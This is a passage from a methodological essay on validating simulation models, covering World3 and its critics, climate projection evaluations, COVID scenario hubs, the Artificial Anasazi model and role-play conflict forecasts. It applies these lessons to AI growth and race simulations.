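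The simulation covers 1900 to 2100. In the standard run, the relationships that held before 1970 continue. Industry grows and uses up a fixed stock of resources. As the stock shrinks, industry has to put more of its capital into obtaining what is left, until it can no longer replace worn-out machines. Farming and health services depend on industry, so they decline too, and population falls. When the modellers doubled the stock, industry grew larger and pollution caused the collapse instead.

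A model with two stocks shows why extra resources make so little difference. Let K be industrial capital, which starts at 1, and R the remaining resources. Running the machines for a year uses K units of resources, and the initial stock of 250 would last 250 years at the initial rate, which is also the supply that World3's designers assumed for 1970. Investment adds 7% a year to capital at first and wear removes 3%. Investment then falls in proportion to the remaining stock:

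dK/dt = (0.07 × R/250 − 0.03)K  and  dR/dt = −K

Capital peaks when R/250 has fallen to 3/7.

| Initial supply, at the initial rate of use | Capital peaks after | Capital at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 250 years | 56 years | 3.9 |
| 500 years | 74 years | 6.7 |
| 1,000 years | 93 years | 12.4 |

Each doubling of the stock delays the peak by about 18 years, roughly the time capital takes to double at its initial growth rate of 4%. It also raises the peak, so the decline that follows is larger.

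World3 adds delays, which make the fall worse. For example, persistent pollution takes 20 years to do its damage. If emissions grow by 4% a year, they reach 2.2 times the level that caused the harm by the time it appears. Population also keeps growing after industry peaks, because a large young generation has yet to have children. Such delays let a quantity grow past the level its surroundings can support, which system dynamicists call overshoot.

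In *On the Confounding of Overshoot and Collapse Predictions by Economic Dynamics*, Lofdahl got the same pattern by modeling a population that lives on a fixed stock of food. A larger stock made the population peak higher and later but never prevented the collapse. Lofdahl concedes that a critic could call this collapse "dialed in", because nothing in the model can replenish the food.

### What the critics changed

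Thirteen researchers at the University of Sussex published the most detailed critique in 1973. *Malthus in, Malthus out?*, by two of them (Julien and Freeman, 1974), describes a test that changed several sectors of World3 at once. The team assumed that people would mine the oceans, make goods last longer, recycle more, control pollution more strictly and grow more food. The simulated population then kept growing until at least 2150.

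In the two-stock model, steady technical progress can have this effect. Suppose the resources each machine needs fall by 5% a year. Capital never grows faster than 4% a year, so total resource use falls by at least about 1% a year, and all future use adds up to at most 100 years' worth at the initial rate. At least 60% of the stock therefore always remains. Growth stops only when the stock falls to 3/7 of its initial level, so capital never peaks. A one-time cut in each machine's needs to a quarter only postpones the peak to year 93, because it is equivalent to quadrupling the stock.

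The Meadows team's optimistic runs used single improvements of this kind. The team told the Sussex group that growth can obviously continue in a model with "exponential technologies", as *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity* (MacNeil, 2025) recounts. The team thought that new technology arrives unevenly and late, and only when societies decide to pursue it. The two teams disagreed more about the world than about the model. In World3, growth continues if efficiency keeps improving fast enough, but rerunning the model cannot show whether efficiency will improve that fast in reality.

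The economist William Nordhaus complained in a 1973 review that Forrester had offered measurement without data. Returning to the subject twenty years later, Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, reduced the argument to a formula for the growth of output per person. With typical values for the shares of labour, capital and resources in production, it is:

g = (h − 0.2n − 0.1μ) ÷ 0.8

Here h is the rate of technical progress, n is population growth, and μ is the share of the remaining resources that people use each year. Nordhaus set n at 1% and μ at 0.5%. Without technical progress, output per person then shrinks by 0.3% a year and is 27% lower after a century. With progress of 1% a year, it grows by 0.9% a year and is about two and a half times as high after a century. Progress of only 0.25% a year is enough to keep output per person from falling, and rich countries had achieved 1 to 2%.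 Nordhaus therefore blamed the collapse on World3's lack of continuing technical progress, and thought that runs with more resources or less pollution failed to test the assumption that mattered.

This formula also builds in a convenient assumption, that labour and machines can replace scarce resources without limit. If some resource is essential, the result is again decline unless technology keeps reducing the need for it. Nordhaus accepts this and calls the dispute empirical.

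Forrester and two colleagues defended the earlier model against Nordhaus in *The debate on World dynamics* (1974). Comparing a single relation in a model with data is harder than it looks. A modeller may ask how birth rates change with income when nothing else changes, but in national statistics, schooling, diet and crowding change too.

The Sussex group also ran a model backwards, apparently Forrester's earlier version, and got a larger population in 1880 than in the 1970s. Dennis Meadows dismissed the result, arguing that reversing time makes deaths add people. Two members of the group replied, correctly, that a model without random elements can run backwards without this change of meaning. But the test is very harsh. If a deviation halves every ten years when the model runs forwards, it doubles every ten years when the model runs backwards, so a 1% error would grow to about 500% in 90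 years. A fairer backcast starts at the early date and runs forwards. Forrester had done this from 1900 to 1970, but Hecox (1976), in *Limits to Growth Revisited*, explains that the purpose was to ensure the model's relations followed the historical pattern, which is closer to calibration than to an out-of-sample test.

### "Malthus in, Malthus out"

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow its food supply. Christopher Freeman called a chapter of the Sussex critique "Malthus with a Computer". His article with Julien, which began as a talk in Brussels in September 1973, took as its title the now familiar phrase, a play on the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out". Julien and Freeman meant that pessimistic data and parameters can only produce pessimistic results, and that the model's rigidity makes those results worse.

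The charge is fair for the result that growth ends, because a fixed stock of essential resources and technology that improves only in single steps imply that result before anyone runs the program. It is less fair for how growth ends. The size of the overshoot depends on how growth and delays interact, and few readers would have guessed that doubling the resources would lead to a pollution crisis. Julien and Freeman themselves credited the model with showing that reactions in one sector can undo a solution in another.

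### Modes of behaviour and dates

The Meadows team said from the start that their graphs showed the system's tendencies, not exact values for particular years. They thought the pattern of feedback loops mattered more than the numbers, because different numbers might change when a collapse happened but not whether it happened. They accused the Sussex group of attacking a "straw man of perfection", arguing that governments have to make decisions before anyone has a perfect model.

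The date of the catastrophe in World3 depended on the numbers used. Julien and Freeman report that industrial capital lasts 14 years on average in the model. Dennis Meadows had calculated that a lifetime of 21 years would bring the catastrophe forward to 1970. Because it had not happened, he concluded that 14 was probably about right.

But the team didn't always limit its claims to modes of behaviour. Hayes points out that the book is full of blunt statements about the future, and Nordhaus quotes its claim that growth would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, Allen (1975) concluded for RAND that Forrester and Meadows had overstated the case for their model. A prediction that collapse will come before 2100 is also very hard to test, because if collapse doesn't come when the standard run says it will, a defender can switch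 to the run with twice the resources.

### Comparisons with data

Graham Turner made the best-known early comparisons of the model with historical data, beginning in 2008 with data for 1970 to 2000 and later extending them to about forty years. Turner compared data for the original variables, including population, food, industrial output, services, resources and pollution, with three runs from the 1972 book. The data fitted the standard run better than the run with very advanced technology or the "stabilized world" run, in which societies also chose to limit growth.

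By 2000 these runs had diverged enough to tell apart, but mostly because two of them assumed changes in technology and policy that the world hadn't made. Ruling those two out shows that the changes didn't happen, but not that the standard run is right about the collapse, which was still to come in that run. Turner also left out the run with doubled resources, the obvious rival explanation for continued growth.

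Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) calibrated a later version of World3 to data for 1995 to 2012. They note that global data exist for the parts of the model that describe growth, but that the assumptions about resources and persistent pollution, the two sectors that cause the collapses, are hard to check.

*Update to Limits to Growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared data on ten variables with four runs of the 2004 version, mostly from 1990 to a year between 2015 and 2020. The new variables were human welfare and ecological footprint, and this time the comparison included the doubled-resources run. Every variable had at least one data series within 20% of the model by an average measure of error, although some of the pollution data were further off. But Herrington had scaled several series to match the model in 1990 or 2000, which made later agreement easier.

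The four runs had barely diverged. Counting ties, the advanced-technology run fit the observed data best for seven variables, the doubled-resources run for six, the standard run for four and the stabilized-world run for three. Herrington explains that the advanced-technology and doubled-resources runs hardly differ before 2020, although one ends in collapse and the other in a moderate decline.

Herrington's figures for recent rates of change are more revealing than those for levels. Over the latest five years of data, food per person fell in all four runs of the model while the actual supply rose. In the standard run, it fell about 2.4 times as fast as the actual supply rose, even though its level was only 15% too low. Human welfare also fell in that run, half as fast as the real index rose.

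Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, used a program to adjust 35 parameters to fit eight data series, covering the last fifty years for most variables and thirty for services. Their best fit had an error 18% smaller than the standard run's and still collapsed from resource depletion between 2024 and 2030. Before recalibration, the error was 0.33 for the standard run and 0.35 for the run with doubled resources. These two runs collapse for different reasons but fit half a century of data almost equally well, which is another case of equifinality. The stock of resources the program settled on also depended on the stock it started its search from.

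Nebel and colleagues warn that the model's relations hold only while the curves are rising, and they caution against relying on its timing of the peak. They note that the human development index began to fall in 2019 and death rates rose in 2020. The pandemic affected both figures, and they concede that World3 cannot reproduce short events of that kind. A commentary on the website Resilience puts the standard run's turning points in the mid-2020s for industrial output and the mid-2030s for population, so the data that could test the first date are only now arriving.

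### Testing the structure as well as the curves

In the 1990s, the system dynamicist Yaman Barlas distinguished two kinds of validation. Tests of behaviour compare a model's output with patterns in real data, such as trends, turning points and the length of cycles. Tests of structure examine how the model works, for example by checking each equation against what people know about the relation it describes, or by checking whether the output still makes sense when the inputs are extreme. Barlas argued that structure should be tested first, since a model can match the data even if its equations misrepresent the causes. The comparisons by Turner and Herrington were all tests of behaviour.

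World3 does somewhat poorly on tests of structure. Its designers multiplied the effects of food, health services, pollution and crowding on life expectancy. Hayes notes that without health services this rule would reduce life expectancy to zero, so the program keeps it between 20 and 80 years. These limits prevent that result but don't explain how health services affect lifespans.

Some variables are also hard to match with anything measurable. The 1992 edition recommended an industrial output of $350 per person, which it said was about South Korea's level. Nordhaus put South Korea's output per person at $7,190. Dennis Meadows replied that the $350 referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars, but by Nordhaus's calculation that was still far too low.

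The recalibration shows that a closer fit to the data can hide a less realistic model. The program raised the labour force participation fraction from 0.75 to 1.02, which would make the workforce larger than the population it comes from. It also lengthened the delay before pollution does harm from 20 years to 116. The largest proportional change was to the lifetime of industrial capital, which rose from 2 years to 15. The original model used 14 years, so this change may only have corrected an odd starting value.

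### Which data can test a turning point

Data from a period of growth mainly test the assumptions about growth. In the two-stock model, capital is almost the same for supplies of 250 and 500 years during most of the rise. After 30 years it is 2.7 with the smaller supply and 3.0 with the larger. It takes about 40 years for the gap to reach 20%, the margin Herrington allowed for levels, and the first peak comes at year 56. If the world had the larger supply, a model that assumed the smaller one would match the data closely for decades and still be wrong about the peak.

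The two cases differ much sooner in investment per unit of capital, the quantity that drives the turn. After 30 years, resource depletion has cut it by 22% with the smaller supply and by 11% with the larger one. A good test of a predicted turning point therefore measures its supposed cause, and the modellers should say in advance what values they expect. The same applies to AI growth models whose curves fit past measurements equally well but diverge later.

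The main quantity to check against World3's standard run is how much capital and energy it takes to obtain resources. In 2012, Turner examined one such measure, the energy gained from oil per unit of energy spent producing it. It had been falling steadily, as one would expect from the standard run. This is better evidence for the mechanism than a matching population curve, but it covers only one resource, and it matters less if other energy sources can replace oil.

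## Climate, epidemic and agent-based models: separating wrong inputs from wrong mechanics

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system. Verifying here means proving the model true, which is far more than checking that a program does what its designer intended. Such a proof would need a closed system, like those in mathematics, where nothing outside the model can affect the result. A groundwater model depends on the porosity of rock that engineers have sampled in only a few places, and on a climate that may change.

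Their example is a promise to stay at home and work on a paper if it rains. If it rains and the speaker is out, the promise looks false, but a death in the family may have called the speaker away. Finding the speaker at home doesn't show that it is raining, because the speaker might also work there on a sunny day. Similarly, when a model doesn't match the data, the fault may lie in its main idea or in any supporting assumption. A match is even harder to interpret, because other models might also fit the data, and two errors may have cancelled out.

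Some hydrologists calibrate a model on half of their data and test it on the other half. Oreskes and colleagues object that the model usually fits the second half poorly, so the modellers adjust it again and the test becomes further calibration. They call the result "forced empirical adequacy". In their view, observations can only partly confirm a model, and the confirmation grows with the number and variety of matches between the model and the observations.

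This is true of every scientific hypothesis, as they say, so it isn't a reason to distrust simulations in particular. Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists considered validation essential and others impossible. Much of that disagreement seems to be about what the word means. If validation means checking that a model matches the world well enough for some purpose, partial confirmation may be enough.

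Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared earlier hydrological models' predictions with what had happened. None of the models had predicted accurately. Usually either the modellers had misunderstood the system, or something outside the model, such as the climate, had changed in a way they didn't expect. In the second case, the model's mechanics might still have been right. Climate scientists have since found a way to tell these two failures apart.

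### Climate projections with the emissions corrected

A climate projection combines a guess about human behaviour with a calculation from physics. The guess is about radiative forcing, the change in the earth's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other influences cause, measured in watts per square metre. The physics turns the forcing into a temperature. A modeller who expects too much coal-burning will project too much warming even if the physics is perfect.

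Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with observed temperatures from each projection's publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. Nobody could have tuned the models to those temperatures, so this was an out-of-sample test. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero.

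They then corrected for the forcing. For each projection they worked out how much forcing the modellers had assumed, and they took the actual forcing from a set of 1,000 estimates based on observations. They calculated how much warming went with each unit of forcing, both in the model and in the world, and multiplied it by 3.7, the forcing that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause:

implied response = 3.7 × warming ÷ increase in forcing

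Suppose a model assumed that forcing would rise by 2 units and projected 1°C of warming, but forcing rose by 1 unit and the world warmed by 0.5°C. Projected warming was double the actual warming, but the implied response is 1.85°C in both cases because each warmed by 0.5°C per unit of forcing. The error therefore came entirely from the assumed emissions. Of the 17 projections, 14 passed this second test.

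| Projection | Warming over time | Warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus 1977 | too high | consistent |
| Schneider and Thompson 1981 | too high | consistent |
| Hansen 1981, scenario 2a | too low | consistent |
| Hansen 1988, scenarios A and B | too high | consistent |
| Hansen 1988, scenario C | too low | too high |
| Rasool and Schneider 1971 | too low | too low |
| Mitchell 1970 | consistent | too high |
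| The other nine | consistent | consistent |

James Hansen's scenario B is the best-known case, because his 1988 projections featured in testimony to the US Congress and critics have attacked them ever since. Hansen called B perhaps the most plausible of the three scenarios, and it projected about 54% more warming than occurred. But its forcing rose 27% faster than the real forcing, mostly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons (a group of industrial gases). Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 to correct for this leaves an excess of roughly 21%, which is within the margin of error. Part of that excess may come from the comparison itself, since the models gave air temperatures everywhere, while the observations used water temperatures at sea, which have risen more slowly.

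Correcting for forcing also exposed a flaw in a projection that had looked accurate, so the correction is more than an excuse for failed projections. Mitchell's 1970 projection had the second most accurate warming trend of the 17, but it showed too much warming per unit of forcing. Like several other models of the 1970s, it assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to new forcing at once, but the oceans absorb heat and slow the warming. It also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low. The two errors cancelled, as Oreskes and colleagues had warned could happen. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, concluded from the study that current models are getting things "right for mostly the right reasons". That is fair for the set as a whole, but Mitchell's projection was right partly by luck.

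The correction itself assumes that warming rises in proportion to forcing, which does not hold in Scenario C. Scenario C failed while A and B passed, but all three came from the same model, so worse physics can't explain the failure. Forcing in Scenario C stopped rising around 2000. Because warming lags behind forcing, the simulated world presumably kept warming for a while, and dividing that warming by almost no extra forcing gave too high a figure.

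### Beating a forecast of no change

Agreement with the data means little if a much simpler forecast would have agreed just as well. Hausfather and colleagues therefore gave each projection a naive rival, a forecast that temperatures would not change at all, and calculated a skill score. In simplified form it is:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of the naive forecast)

A perfect projection scores 1, and one that is no better than a forecast of no change scores 0. Scenario B overshot the actual warming by 54%, and a forecast of no change would have missed all of it, so Scenario B's score should be about 0.46. The published figure is 0.48. The 17 projections averaged 0.69, and even the worst, Rasool and Schneider's, scored 0.19.

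How impressive this is depends on which forecast it is compared with. In the early 1970s "no change" was a serious forecast, because scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades. By 2001 few experts would have predicted no change, so a better comparison would have been a forecast that the recent trend would continue.

The seventeen projections also amount to fewer than seventeen independent tests, because three came from one model and all covered the same planet in overlapping decades. One of the four evaluators worked at the NASA institute where Hansen had built the 1988 model, but the team published its data and code, so anyone who suspects favouritism can repeat the calculation.

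### Epidemics: choosing the scenario that came closest

Epidemiologists also face unknown inputs, and must deal with them much faster. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, founded in December 2020, asked several teams to project cases, hospitalisations and deaths under the same four scenarios in each round. The four might pair high or low vaccination with a more or less infectious variant. Between February 2021 and November 2022 the Hub released 14 rounds of projections, each covering 12 to 52 weeks.

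*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by people who had taken part in the Hub, assessed whether the scenarios were realistic separately from whether the projections were good. A pair of scenario assumptions succeeded if reality fell between the low and high values. For example, if a round assumed that either 70% or 80% of people would get vaccinated, a true figure of 76% counted as a success. Of the 28 pairs of assumptions, 19 could be compared with data, and 14 of those succeeded.

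New variants were a bigger problem. In half of the rounds, a variant that was not in the scenarios became dominant, on average 22 weeks after the start. Fixing the scenarios and publishing the results took another five weeks on average, so some projections were out of date almost as soon as they appeared. The Hub never released its tenth round, because Omicron emerged first.

To judge the projections, Howerton and colleagues needed weeks in which the inputs had been about right. They dropped every week after an unforeseen variant had become dominant, and in the remaining weeks they kept only the scenarios closest to what happened. This left 292 weeks, many of them the same calendar week in different rounds. They couldn't divide deaths by infectiousness, as climate scientists divide warming by forcing, because deaths in an epidemic don't change in proportion to infectiousness.

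In those weeks, the teams' combined 95% intervals contained the true figure only about 79% of the time, so it fell outside them roughly four times as often as the Hub had allowed for. The individual models did far worse, with typical coverage of 40 to 42%.

The combined projections did better partly because of how the Hub combined them. Suppose one model projects between 100 and 200 deaths and another between 400 and 500. Averaging the ends of the two ranges gives 250 to 350, which overlaps neither model's range. The Hub instead treated the models as rival hypotheses and pooled their probabilities, which here gives a range of roughly 100 to 500, so disagreement between the models shows up as uncertainty in the result. From the fourth round it also left out the highest and lowest values.

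This evaluation compared the Hub with a naive forecast that the numbers would stay at their current level, with their usual variation. On a score that penalises both misses and needlessly wide intervals, the Hub did better on average by 46% for cases, 39% for hospitalisations and 58% for deaths. Results varied widely, and in the Hub's worst round for cases, its score was more than three times as bad as the naive forecast's.

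The Hub also did worse than a tougher benchmark, a set of ordinary forecasts made only four weeks ahead. Its score for deaths was about twice as bad. This is unsurprising because those forecasters had more recent data, but Howerton and colleagues chose the Hub's best scenarios after the event, an advantage the forecasters didn't have. Both groups correctly identified whether numbers were rising, flat or falling 43% of the time, against 33% for guessing. The Hub identified only 24% of the increases, which are what hospitals most need to know about.

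A model with the right mechanics should do best when its inputs are right, which is another check worth copying. Howerton and colleagues compared the realistic scenario-weeks with the others in 42 combinations of round and outcome, and the realistic ones did best in only 24. In the other 18, a scenario further from the truth did at least as well, so some of the Hub's successes were probably accidents.

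The projections for the Delta wave of 2021 had wrong mechanics in this sense. Two rounds assumed a range of infectiousness that included Delta's actual value, but they still missed the wave's timing and size. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast and that people changed their behaviour when cases fell in early summer. The projections did indicate that a resurgence was likely, and a health official might reasonably have cared more about that than about their accuracy score. The first Omicron rounds performed well, perhaps because early data from South Africa had given the teams good inputs and behaviour was fairly stable.

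Rerunning the old models with the inputs that turned out to be true would be a cleaner test. Howerton and colleagues recommend this but did not do it. The team that tested CovidSim did not fully do this, so it is hard to tell how much of that model's error came from its mechanics.

### The Artificial Anasazi

Agent-based models of societies can rarely be checked against a long record of outcomes. Long House Valley in Arizona became famous among modellers because it has such a record. People whom archaeologists call the Kayenta Anasazi, ancestors of today's Pueblo peoples, farmed the valley until about 1300 and then left. Archaeologists have estimated how many households lived there in each year, and tree rings, pollen and sediments show how much maize the land could have produced.

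*Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi* (Axtell, Epstein and colleagues, 2002) puts simulated households into this landscape. A household of five needs 800 kg of maize a year and can store two years' supply. If its stores and expected harvest fall short, it moves to the nearest free plot that can feed it, or leaves the valley if there is none. When a daughter marries, she starts a new household.

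An earlier version of the model had produced far too many people. The team then let households differ in how long they lived and when they stopped having children. They searched for the values of eight parameters that best matched the historical population. The best runs followed the record closely, with a peak soon after 1100 and a steep decline before 1300. Axtell and colleagues concluded that the differences between households were "crucial to the high fidelity of the model".

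This was calibration, since the team used the same population record to set the parameters and judge the fit. Eight is also a lot of parameters, which makes a close fit easier to get. Larooij and Törnberg quote the mathematician John von Neumann on this danger: "with four parameters I can fit an elephant".

Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, rebuilt the model and compared it with a simpler model that has no births, marriages or moves. The simpler model assumes that the valley is always at its carrying capacity, the number of households that the land could feed in each year. Simulating the households' behaviour improved the fit only modestly, and the success of the full model depended on two parameters that adjust the carrying capacity. One scales all the harvests, and the other sets how much they vary.

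The yields listed in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi* make it possible to see why those two matter so much. A plot in the north of the valley yields 821 kg in a normal year under the default settings. Suppose the quality of plots follows a bell curve around that average, with a standard deviation equal to the model's variance setting. At the default of 0.1, about 60% of the plots can feed a household. The calibrated model cuts all harvests to 56% and raises the variation to 0.4. The average plot then yields only 460 kg, and the share that can feed a household depends heavily on the weather:

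| Year | Average yield after calibration | Plots that can feed a household |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 403 kg | 0.7% |
| Normal | 460 kg | 3% |
| Wet | 553 kg | 13% |

A wet year has about nineteen times as many usable plots as a dry one. With settings like these, almost any rule that makes people settle where they can feed themselves will produce a population that follows the drought record.

Janssen's result, if anything, supports the idea that the environment controlled the valley's population, because the environmental data alone reproduce most of the curve. But it undermines the claim that differences between households were crucial. A follow-up study, *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior*, mentions a related criticism, that the model is only one candidate explanation among many.

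The most informative result was a mismatch after 1300, when the simulated valley could still have fed a smaller population in its northern part but the real valley was empty. Axtell and colleagues inferred that something besides hunger emptied the valley. They suggest that epidemic disease may have reduced the population further, or that too few people remained to maintain their institutions. Oreskes and colleagues thought models were most useful for challenging what people already believe, and this is a good example. The inference depends on the calibrated harvest level, since a slightly lower one might have emptied the simulated valley too.

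### An economic model that had to forecast

Economists have more data than archaeologists, and new figures arrive every quarter. Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) used such data in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* to test a model of Austria with millions of simulated people and firms in 64 industries. They took most of the parameters directly from national accounts, censuses and business records, which left less room to adjust them until the output looked right.

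For each test, Poledna and colleagues set their model to match the economy in a particular quarter, ran it forwards many times, and compared the results with what happened next. They did the same with standard benchmark models of three main kinds. The simplest, an autoregression, predicts a variable from its own recent values. A vector autoregression uses the recent values of several variables together. The third is the kind of model that central banks use, in which households and firms plan ahead rationally. The researchers found that their model could "compete" with these benchmarks.

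An earlier draft, *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model* (Poledna, Miess and Hommes, 2020), claimed more. Its abstract said that the model could "significantly outperform" the benchmarks in the long run, a claim the published abstract omits. Still, doing as well as the benchmarks is an achievement for a type of model that critics accuse of being able to match anything, because these forecasts could have failed.

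The contribution of the millions of agents is less clear. The simulated people and firms form their expectations about growth and inflation with a small autoregression, which is also one of the methods the model is compared against. If the model forecasts about as well as that autoregression, the agents may be adding little to the headline figures. They do allow forecasts for single industries, which a simple autoregression of national output cannot give.

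In one exercise the team gave every model the actual paths of imports, exports and government spending. This serves the same purpose as the climate scientists' correction, because an economist shouldn't be faulted for failing to predict a government's budget.

Frequent data help much less when the events are rare. Hommes and Poledna argue in *Forecasting economic crises* that agent-based models suit crises better than standard models do, because standard models usually leave out the feedback that causes crises. Their study covers three crises in the euro area (the recession after 2008, the debt crisis and the pandemic), so even a model with no forecasting skill might do well by chance.

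### Several patterns at once

Many different models could reproduce the Anasazi population curve, so matching it was weak evidence for any one of them. Ecologists who build agent-based models partly address this problem with pattern-oriented modelling. They list several patterns observed in the real system, rather than fitting one curve as closely as possible. The patterns are preferably at different levels, such as how individuals move, how groups form and how the total changes. The ecologists then write alternative rules for the agents and discard any that fail to reproduce all the patterns together. Each pattern can be quite rough.

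Suppose a wrong set of rules has a 30% chance of reproducing any one pattern after tuning. If three patterns are unrelated, its chance of reproducing all of them is 2.7%. If all three result from a single input, the chance stays near 30%, and matching the extra patterns provides almost no further evidence that the rules are right.

Artificial Anasazi shows why this caveat matters. The model reproduced where households lived as well as how many there were. Settlements clustered along the boundaries between the valley's land zones and moved north over the centuries. The team had tuned the parameters only to the total population, so this looks like an independent success. Carrying capacity alone can't reproduce the pattern, because it gives only the number of households the valley could support.

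But the rules required households to live within a kilometre of their field and in a less productive zone than the field, whenever such a site existed. A straight line from such a home to its field crosses a zone boundary, so the home must be within a kilometre of one, and the clustering follows largely from the rule. The team drew on studies of historic Pueblo communities for its rules, which gives this rule some independent support, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems. The move north may also come mostly from the environmental data, since the best land in the later period was there.

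Some AI simulations have in effect already been tested this way. In the race game, GPT-5.4-nano matched people's average rate of unsafe choices but did not match a second pattern, how they played over a whole game. Growth models could be tested similarly by checking whether one set of mechanics reproduces the past course of time horizons, coding uplift and revenue together.

### What AI simulations have

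The tests in this section required repeated outcomes, measured inputs, projections that nobody could change afterwards, and a naive forecast for comparison. World3 has had trouble meeting the first requirement because the collapse it projects can happen only once. AI simulations vary considerably in how many of these requirements they meet.

| AI simulation | Repeated outcomes | Measured inputs | Archived projections | Naive rival |
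|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth models | time horizons, but not full automation | computing power, but hardly software progress | yes | steady doubling |
| Race models | only among volunteers in experiments | set by the experimenter | registered predictions | no effect of risk |
| Language models in people's roles | answers and choices of many people | interviews, rules of the game | seldom | most common answer |
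| Strategy games about an AI race | none, as the race happens once | few | a few records of games | none in use |

Language models that simulate people are the easiest to test, because there are many real people to compare them with. The simulated Americans of Park and colleagues, for example, outperformed a naive baseline on survey questions but not in economic games. For race models, the naive baseline is that risk doesn't affect how people play, and the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han could not rule it out.

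For growth models a forecast of no change would be far too easy to beat, since AI has been improving for years. A fairer rival is the doubling time of seven months that METR had measured for 2019 to 2025. Starting from the 15-minute time horizon of early 2025, and leaving aside any speed-up of research, the candidates predict:

| Curve | After 6 months | After 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 27 minutes | 1.8 hours |
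| Doubling every 4.5 months | 38 minutes | 5.4 hours |
| First doubling in 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter | 38 minutes | 12 hours |

Nobody could have told the last two apart after six months, but after twenty months they differ by a factor of more than two, and both are far from the naive alternative. A later measurement made in the same way as the first can therefore give evidence about the shape of the curve long before anyone automates coding, though it can't show whether the curve will keep that shape up to the threshold.

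Separating inputs from mechanics is harder. The natural counterpart of warming per unit of forcing is the number of times the time horizon doubles for each doubling of effective compute. Computing power is fairly easy to estimate, but effective compute also includes software efficiency, and Epoch AI's range for improvement in software efficiency is twofold to fiftyfold a year. If computing power grows fourfold in a year, effective compute doubles between 3 and 7.6 times, with two doublings from computing power and between 1 and 5.6 from software. If the time horizon doubles three times in that year, it doubles between 0.4 and 1 times for each doubling of effective compute. Two models that assume 0.5 and 0.9 would both fit that range. Over the next six doublings of effective compute, the first would predict an eightfold increase in the time horizon and the second about a 42-fold increase.

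Better measurements of software progress would narrow that range. Modellers can also make later tests easier, with little extra work, by publishing the inputs they expect for each year along with the result. If an AI forecaster publishes only a date and it turns out to be wrong, later readers can't tell whether the error came from the assumptions about chips, the assumptions about software or the equations. Hausfather and colleagues could use an early climate paper only if it gave both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide levels, and they found eleven such papers from before the mid-1990s. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes shared software that gives epidemiologists a standard way to collect, combine and evaluate projections from many teams.

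## War games and role-play compared with what happened

An AI race can happen only once, but strikes, takeover bids and border crises happen often, so researchers can check whether people who act out these conflicts make the same decisions as the real parties. The best evidence comes from experiments that counted failures as well as successes. The famous military games are harder to learn from because people mostly remember the ones that seemed to come true.

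### Predicting eight conflicts

The forecasting researcher Kesten Green compared three ways of predicting decisions in real conflicts. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) used six conflicts. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) kept five of these and added three. Each conflict's description stopped shortly before a decision, and the forecasters chose the decision they thought most likely from a short list.

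Some forecasters, mostly students, read the description and relied on their own judgement. Experts in game theory received the same material by email. Other students acted out the conflict. Each took one role, then met and negotiated with the people playing the other parties, usually for an hour or less. Each group's decision counted as its forecast.

The table gives the share of correct forecasts.

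| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' demand for state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Takeover bid for a telephone company | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steel company's investment in new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
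| One employee's pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria's dispute over the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The game theorists did no better than the students who used their own judgement, and barely better than guessing. More experienced game theorists were no more accurate than newcomers. The role-players beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts, which would happen by chance only one time in 256 if the two methods were equally good. Before hearing the results, 77 academics, students and practitioners estimated how accurate each group would be. Their median estimates were 50% for the game theorists and 40% for the role-players.

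Having several groups play each conflict improved accuracy further. A single group was wrong 38% of the time, but the groups' most common decision was right in seven of the eight conflicts. The exception was the artists' protest. The government gave in, which just four of the 14 groups predicted, and adding more groups would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

### Objections to the experiments

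The choice of cases is open to criticism. The 2002 study included a drug company's decision about one of its products, which game theorists predicted correctly 84% of the time and role-players 76%. J. Scott Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, removed this case because the board members had nobody on the other side to negotiate with, which cut the game theorists' average from 37% to 28%. The exclusion fits Armstrong's earlier suggestion that role-play works best for interactions, but it came after the results. With the case included, role-players still led by 64% to 37%.

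Researchers might also have picked conflicts that are unusually hard to judge from a description, making role-play look more accurate than it is. Armstrong checked this and found that role-play cut the errors of unaided judgement by about half in both easy and hard cases. Green's three new conflicts were of kinds that game theorists had tried to predict. The game theorists did better on these, with 39% correct, but the role-players scored 63%. Green never required the game theorists to build formal models, so the studies test their forecasts rather than game theory itself.

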